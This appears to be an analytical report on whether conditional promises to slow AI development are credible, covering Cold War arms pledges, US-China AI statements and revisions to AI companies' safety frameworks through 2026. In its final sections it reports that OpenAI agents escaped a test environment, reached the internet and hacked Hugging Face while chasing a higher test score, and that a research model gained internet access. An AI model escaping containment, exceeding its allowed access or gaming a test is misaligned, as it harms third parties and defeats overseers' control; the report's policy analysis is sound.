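President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, expanded its own weapons programme and by the mid-1970s was hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

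The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised the matter the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American experts argued for years over whether to believe them.

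Insiders provided much better evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and that the military had caused the outbreak. Detection thus took more than 14 years from the day the treaty took effect, even though the programme involved thousands of staff and had a fatal accident about four years into that period.

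Nixon's first move, renouncing biological weapons, failed as a signal because Soviet officials could not verify it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the renunciation and assumed the Americans were hiding a programme, as the Soviets were. The United States had closed its programme but had no way to prove it. It had also judged the weapons to be of little military use to a country with nuclear arms, so even a Soviet official who believed Nixon could have concluded that he had given up nothing he wanted.

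AI development falls between this case and the nuclear tests in how easily rivals can monitor it. Large data centres are easier to see than fermenters in a vaccine factory, but rivals may be unable to tell what the chips inside are doing. The Soviet case supports Scher and Thiergart's emphasis on interviews and whistleblowers, though it also suggests that a state can keep insiders quiet for a long time.

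### What the United States and China have promised on AI

The United States and China did not promise to slow AI development, even conditionally, in any statement or agreement on AI that they reached between November 2024 and November 2026. They have agreed on one use of AI that they consider unacceptable, on holding talks, and on warning each other about accidents.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these statements in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to both governments' accounts of the meeting, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for care in developing military AI. The statement set no condition, provided no way to check compliance, and did not require either country to give up anything it was known to want. The Biden administration had already adopted the policy of human control for American nuclear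 forces in 2022.

The next agreement came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" as the seventh of eight results. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published its own account on September 25 in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

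*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints the two passages together, and they are nearly identical. The White House text schedules the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese text "in" November. The White House text also refers to "super intelligence", or SI, President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House said that the two countries had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference in terms is harmless in a promise to talk, but two governments that cannot agree on a name for the technology would have more difficulty defining which training runs to stop.

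Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because officials had already held one. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce counted a discussion during that month's trade talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

#### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Around November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience that the United States had begun work on a new round of dialogue, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had announced a date.

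Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, does not mention a session of the two countries' AI dialogue in its account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Five days later, an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as set for November. If officials had held a separate session by then, they had not publicised it.

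Neither government has explained who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other, or how the other should respond to a warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared answers, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A working channel would help a future agreement to slow down, because it could stop a false alarm from restarting the race. It would not verify anything, since each government would choose what to report. Before the November talks, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian proposed stricter rules in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and a penalty, which would act as a small forfeit, for not reporting one.

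#### What the leaders have said about limits

Trump ruled out new restrictions on AI before the September summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said that he expected AI to be a big topic but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. After the Shenzhen meeting, however, he told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails, though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

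Xi publicly supports cooperation more warmly but is no more specific about limits. According to Xinhua, he called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman had said that China wanted to continue the dialogue and keep the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Neither statement includes an offer to slow Chinese development if the United States slows its own.

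Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement.

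In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead over China. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those limits may slow China without committing the United States to slow down. A Chinese official could reasonably read them as evidence that Washington prefers to win the race. The United States has not promised to slow down, and in the Pittsburgh experiments, a promise did little good when it contradicted the speaker's last action.

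A mutual limit is most likely to emerge on what developers must do before they release a model. Bessent put pre-release checks of advanced systems on the American agenda for November, though China's summary of the September agreement did not mention them. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the two sides should take up these checks next, because a channel for reporting incidents is useful only after something has gone wrong. A shared rule on pre-release testing could delay some models, and each side could observe when the other released them. The rule would not necessarily limit training or the use of unreleased models inside companies.

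### Why the historical record may mislead

These five cases are not a representative sample, so a rival cannot use the share of promises kept in them to estimate the probability that an AI pledge will hold. Historians remember the test moratorium because it collapsed dramatically and the 1991 cuts because they were large. The EU's offer is easy to study mainly because the EU published its target and repeated it for years. Nobody has a complete list of the conditional offers that governments made and their rivals ignored, and most of those offers probably left little trace.

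Undetected cheating distorts the record in the other direction, making pledges look more reliable than they were. An observer in 1978 would have thought both superpowers were keeping the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. Other pledges that appear to have been kept may also have been broken without anyone finding out, especially where compliance is hard to observe.

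States also tend to promise what they already intended to do. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought he did not need, and Bush withdrew artillery shells that had lost their purpose. In a 1996 article, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance with treaties is often high because the treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. A good record of compliance therefore does not show that states would comply with a demanding treaty.

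Suppose governments make ten promises. Six cover things they would have given up anyway, and they keep all six. The other four require a real sacrifice, and they keep two. When a government promises to stop a training run it badly wants, the relevant rate would be 50%, which is below the two-thirds confidence a rival needs in the AI stag hunt. A rival that looked only at the overall rate of 80% would wrongly conclude that the promise meets that threshold.

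Selection bias could also make conditional pledges look less reliable than they are. Governments that trust each other rarely need to state their conditions for restraint, so explicit conditional pledges may be most common between bitter rivals, who would struggle to cooperate anyway. Four of the five cases here involve the United States and the Soviet Union. Two AI companies in the same country, or even the United States and China, might keep such pledges more reliably.

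The most informative cases are those in which a state gave up something it was about to do and its rival could see this. Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing from 1985 to 1987 comes closest, because it continued through more than 20 American tests. It is good evidence that a government can, for a while, keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage, but the United States did not stop testing. The Lima statement is much less informative. Even if both governments keep humans in control of nuclear weapons for decades, that will reveal almost nothing about whether either would give up an AI system it wanted to build.

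## AI developers' conditional promises before July 2026, and how they were kept

AI developers made promises about restraint years before the public debate of 2026. They published most of these promises, and often the later changes too, so a rival can compare the versions. A developer breaks a promise if the condition is met and it doesn't do what it promised, and revises one if it changes the terms before then. If the condition is never met, nobody finds out whether the developer would have kept the promise.

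### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

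OpenAI promised to stop if a careful rival was about to succeed, whereas most restraint pledges ask the rival to slow down. If two developers had made this promise, only the one behind would have had to stop, so they could not have ended up waiting for each other. But they would have had to agree on which was behind, which is difficult when each keeps its best models secret.

OpenAI did not specify who would decide whether a project was value-aligned or who would estimate its chances of success. It is also unclear whether the promise applied to a rival that was level with OpenAI. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and if it stayed ahead of its rivals, the promise would never require it to step aside.

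OpenAI never publicly invoked the clause. It may have come closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and, according to press reports, approached Anthropic about a merger. No merger followed, and the board did not publicly cite the Charter as a reason for the approach.

Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles that omitted the promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although omitting a promise is not the same as withdrawing it. Altman had written that month that the technology should be shared broadly, "for no one to have the ring", an aim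 that fits poorly with helping a single project reach AGI first.

OpenAI never declared that the clause's condition had been met, so the clause is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if a rival did meet it. It does show that a promise can lose its force without anyone being able to identify a breach when only the party that made it judges whether the condition is met.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

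From 2023, AI companies also published safety frameworks, which specify the protections a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities. These are mainly promises about safeguards, but a company that cannot build the safeguards in time is supposed to delay the model. A clause that lets the company weaken the safeguards therefore also lets it avoid the delay.

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Anthropic wrote that it was not acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models" did. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen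 its restrictions only after consulting governments, and only if AI would help in the defence.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This made its commitment to pause more believable, because a company that has promised investors rapid growth and pays its staff partly in shares may be unable to stop without losing investors and staff. The 2026 version of the policy does not include the financial promise.

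The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception, which remained as a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

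OpenAI added a similar clause, with stricter conditions, to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It may then reduce its own safeguards in that area only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the reduction, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

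In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, the clause applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one. That difference matters because outsiders can examine a released model, but OpenAI would struggle to confirm what safeguards a competitor applies to a model it uses only internally. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

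Google DeepMind has been less definite. In February 2025, it called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not take them (Google DeepMind, 2025). The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* applies the same reasoning to "certain mitigations", which would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The April 2026 version uses the same wording.

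This is not quite a conditional pledge, because Google DeepMind does not promise in the passage to adopt those mitigations if others do, or say that it will drop them if others don't. It also does not identify the mitigations or the relevant organisations. A competitor could reasonably conclude that Google DeepMind would be more willing to act alongside others, but could not accuse it of breaking a promise.

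### How one developer's lapse can spread

Each of these exceptions makes sense for a single company. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, strict safeguards on a similar model achieve little, because people can use the rival's instead. The exceptions become a problem when several companies reason this way.

Suppose five developers each block 99% of dangerous requests, and each may relax its safeguards if any rival falls short. If one releases a model that blocks only 50%, the other four could each drop to 60% and still be "more protective" than that developer. Its safeguards would become the standard for the others, and all five could end up far below 99%.

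The more rivals there are, the more likely this is to start. If each of four rivals has an independent 10% chance of lapsing in a given year, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not rise could stop relaxed safeguards from spreading between developers, depending on the kind of danger. With misuse, the same criminals can try every model, so a second poorly safeguarded model may add little risk. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, each careless developer adds a separate risk. If each has an independent 3% chance of causing a disaster, four together create a risk of about 11.5%. OpenAI's condition should then forbid it from relaxing its safeguards, although OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

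The exception Anthropic adopted in 2024 could have led companies to lower their safeguards before any rival had done so, because it applied when a rival was merely "on track" to pass a threshold without safeguards. Two companies with that exception could each have lowered their safeguards because they expected the other to, and so confirmed each other's fears. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the same mutual fear leads reluctant countries to arm. OpenAI's requirement to confirm that the rival has already acted is an improvement, though confirmation takes time and a company under pressure may not want to wait.

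### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic never used its exception, but it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

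| Version | What Anthropic would do if a rival were less careful |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Keep its safeguards, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Possibly lower its safeguards, while admitting the danger and lobbying for regulation |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep a more modest set of safeguards, and delay its models only in certain competitive situations |
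| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, but "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. Previously, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals raise theirs, or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry.

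An appendix to the new policy contains the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it at least matches their precautions. A third commitment, which doesn't require a delay, is to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguards when they would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the rival.

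These commitments do not cover the situation in which restraint is hardest. If Anthropic were level with three competitors, two careful and one reckless, neither commitment would require it to delay, because it would have no lead and could not have strong evidence that all its rivals were safe. If the two careful companies had adopted the same terms, they could also continue, so one reckless developer near the frontier would release all the others from having to delay.

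Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead is more promising, because it would slow down before its rivals did. This resembles Scott Alexander's fallback plan, in which safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety. But the commitment gives a rival that wants Anthropic to keep waiting no reason to be careful. That rival only has to stay far enough behind, and a rival that catches up recklessly ends the delay.

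Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation applied. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that it is very hard to learn how capable a competitor's internal models are, let alone how well the competitor protects them. He describes the competitor commitments as an attempt to signal intentions rather than to solve a coordination problem, and thinks that, as written, they have "pretty low" benefits and drawbacks.

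#### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company might be unable to build some of the protections that the old policy implied for future models. The company had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high.

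Karnofsky argues that a company that paused in this grey zone would persuade few people of the danger. He expects it would look deluded and help rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, because nobody can suspect it of just wanting to avoid defeat. This is a fair objection to a pause that uses up the developer's lead, but a short trial pause need not do so.

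Karnofsky's most useful evidence is about how a promise to pause affects the company that made it. Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But any developer that judges whether its own trigger has been met would face the same pressure, including one that had to decide whether its rivals had slowed enough to oblige it to follow. This is a good argument for letting outsiders judge and for making fewer promises.

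Karnofsky also denies that the competition resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also see it as an opportunity. The situation he describes differs from a prisoner's dilemma only if those companies would also prefer racing to a joint slowdown, in which case no conditional promise could persuade them to slow down. He does not name the companies, so readers cannot check whether they have that preference.

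Anthropic softened its position slightly in April, adding that it might pause even where the competitor commitments did not apply. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases. That promise is almost impossible to break because it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause.

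### A revised promise is not a kept one

Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause, because it changed the policy by its own published procedure before it had declared that any model required a pause. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, about a year before Anthropic made it. That delay is some evidence that the company could not drop its commitments on a whim.

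Anthropic had also honoured an important part of the old policy. In May 2025, it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it introduced the stricter safeguards it had promised for that case. These took a lot of work across the company, and Karnofsky believes it would not have achieved the same protection without the policy. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will accept moderate burdens to keep its word, but keeping this promise did not require it to give up its competitive position.

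Anthropic revised its commitments even in this successful case. In 2023, it had promised to define the tests for the next level of danger before training models that needed the stricter safeguards, but it dropped this promise in March 2025. In the month it introduced the safeguards, it also narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that theft by a few employees would not significantly affect the dangers in question. That may well be right, but the company was revising its requirements just as it had to meet them.

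A rival deciding whether to slow down should count a revised promise as a broken one, because it loses as much from either, unless it gets enough notice of the revision to speed up again. Suppose a developer made ten promises, kept five, revised three shortly before they fell due, and never faced the conditions of the other two. Judged by their final terms, it kept every promise that came due. But a rival that had relied on the original terms would have got what it expected in only five cases out of eight, or 63%. That is just below the two-thirds confidence that a developer needs in the AI stag hunt.

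The old policy's wording made the loss of trust worse. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone, though it could always change the policy. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not have followed. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

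Their defence of honesty is persuasive, since a rival is better off knowing that a developer will not stop alone than counting on a pause that never comes. The revision also makes Anthropic's later pledge easier to interpret. In June 2026 the company wrote that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did, which repeated its position from February. The two statements are at least consistent, as they would not have been if the June pledge had followed a promise to pause alone.

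### What Demis Hassabis said at Davos

Some conditional promises exist only as remarks. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. One of the London strikers, Michaël Trazzi, asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. The request was modest, because the statement would not have committed Google DeepMind to stopping unless the others agreed. Hassabis did not make the statement during the strike.

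Hassabis came closer at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes the account in Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI approached.

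Hassabis's answer falls short of what the strikers wanted. Chang asked what he would advocate, and he did not commit Google DeepMind, whose parent company might disagree with him. Her question also assumed that everyone else was already willing, which is the main difficulty. A conditional cooperator would have said yes, but so would a determined racer who thought the situation would never arise. Rivals therefore learned less from his answer than they would have from a flat refusal.

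The remark still had some value because it put Hassabis on record in favour of a joint pause, and he would lose some credibility if he later opposed one. His later conduct was consistent with the remark. By July he was proposing government oversight and a possible coordinated slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

### How researchers have scored companies' promises

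Most of the evidence above comes from a few companies' own documents. Researchers have also tried to measure more systematically whether AI companies keep their promises, starting with the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023. Seven companies made them at first, and 16 had done so by the following summer. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content, but none was a promise to slow down.

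*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

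A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret and could earn credit only for what they had published. A company that described mediocre precautions at length could outscore one that kept excellent precautions secret. The scores therefore measure how much evidence of compliance companies offer. A lack of evidence is a serious problem for a rival deciding whether to trust a company, but it is not evidence of cheating.

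The commitments companies made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul were closer to a restraint pledge. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. This promise did not depend on what rivals did.

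The deadline makes the promise to publish unusually easy to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published such policies by late 2025, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The other six had either missed the deadline by months or published something that METR did not count. Any that had published nothing had plainly broken a promise that would have been very easy to keep.

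*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified the abilities at which development would pause. Without such limits, a company can always claim that it has not reached the point at which it promised to stop.

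These grades apply to what companies wrote and don't show whether a company followed its framework, however strong or weak. Public evidence is least helpful for judging whether companies kept the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high. A company that quietly abandoned such a model would look the same to outsiders as one that had never faced the choice.

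## The 2026 calls to slow AI development together

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

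A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. More than 1,200 had signed by the following day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the total later reached 1,386. Several signatories help run their companies, including Dario Amodei and other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

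*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. It said each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

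John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt because a developer that sees the danger may still race if it suspects that its rivals don't see it. After July, a worried executive could at least cite executives at other companies who shared the concern.

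But the letter is weak evidence of what any company would do. Most of the signers don't decide how fast their employers move, and those who do, such as Amodei, gave up nothing by signing. A developer determined to race could have signed too, because the tools would take time to build and would also restrain its rivals. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

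### Amodei's plan and its one unconditional step

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for calling for this now. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, he thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

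Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. His change of mind matters to a rival because a higher estimate of the danger can make a developer that was determined to race willing to slow down if others do. Although a rival cannot observe Amodei's estimate, it can see the evidence he cites, the most dramatic part of which came from OpenAI.

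Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them without waiting for anybody else.

| Step | What would happen | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check a company's safety practices | Nothing, for Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Other companies, and government support where the law is an obstacle |
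| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments | Those governments, and some way to verify that they comply |

The unconditional step does not slow anything by itself. Evaluators can help rivals see whether Anthropic is slowing, but every measure in the plan that would limit Anthropic's speed requires others to act first. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

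He wrote that if the democracies slowed down without China by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In November he described that lead as rarely more than 6 to 12 months, yet in September he hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. By his own figures, a slowdown among American companies could deliver at most the lower end of what he wanted, unless China also slowed or export controls widened the gap.

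### What his rivals replied

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's account. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote an hour after it appeared that "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the evening Demis Hassabis, by then the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

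Musk, Altman and Hassabis promised nothing in their replies. Musk agreed with an argument. Altman agreed that "we" need to do something, which could mean OpenAI, the industry or the government. Hassabis approved of a direction but left open details such as how much to slow down and who would check. Anthropic's pledge in June at least included a forecast of the company's own conduct. None of the three men said what his company would do if the others slowed, so a rival could not later accuse any of them of breaking his word.

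Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella also supported the essay, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented, and Washington then called it a hoax. Huang's dissent is probably more informative than the endorsements, because the endorsers gave up nothing by agreeing.

Altman did make one visible sacrifice that weekend. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay was a sacrifice because OpenAI needs enormous sums to buy computing power, but it was smaller than it first appeared, since by the end of September the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Staying private also does not slow a company's training of models.

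Late that night the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suited them. Slowing down alone would be strong evidence that a company was sincere, but a company that refused could still be sincere about a joint slowdown, because in the stag hunt a conditional cooperator races when it expects its rivals to race.

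### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a meeting with President Trump. In the one-page document, the companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. A company that ignored it would therefore risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty.

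The accord does not limit the pace of development. Basu summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. On the same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Amodei wanted the industry to slow down and Huang did not, but both signed. Because people with opposing views sent the same signal, which is known as pooling, a rival could learn little from a signature.

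The accord could still help a later agreement. If its outside evaluators actually gained access to every signatory, each company could more easily learn whether the others had slowed. However, the accord has no Chinese signatory, and its signatories did not agree on what the evaluators would measure.

### OpenAI's pauses and the November models

OpenAI also stopped some of its own work during these months. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported at the time in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and said its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

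Neither pause depended on what rivals did. OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, and it resumed after making repairs. A company intent on beating its rivals would have done much the same, since escaped models bring lawsuits and hostile attention from governments. The pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did, but they do show that a leading company can stop its most advanced training for eleven days and then resume.

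The second pause was also narrow. While it was in force, OpenAI held its annual developer conference, launched a new personal assistant and signed the White House accord. Outsiders could not have detected the pause from OpenAI's products alone. On the day of the conference, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems.

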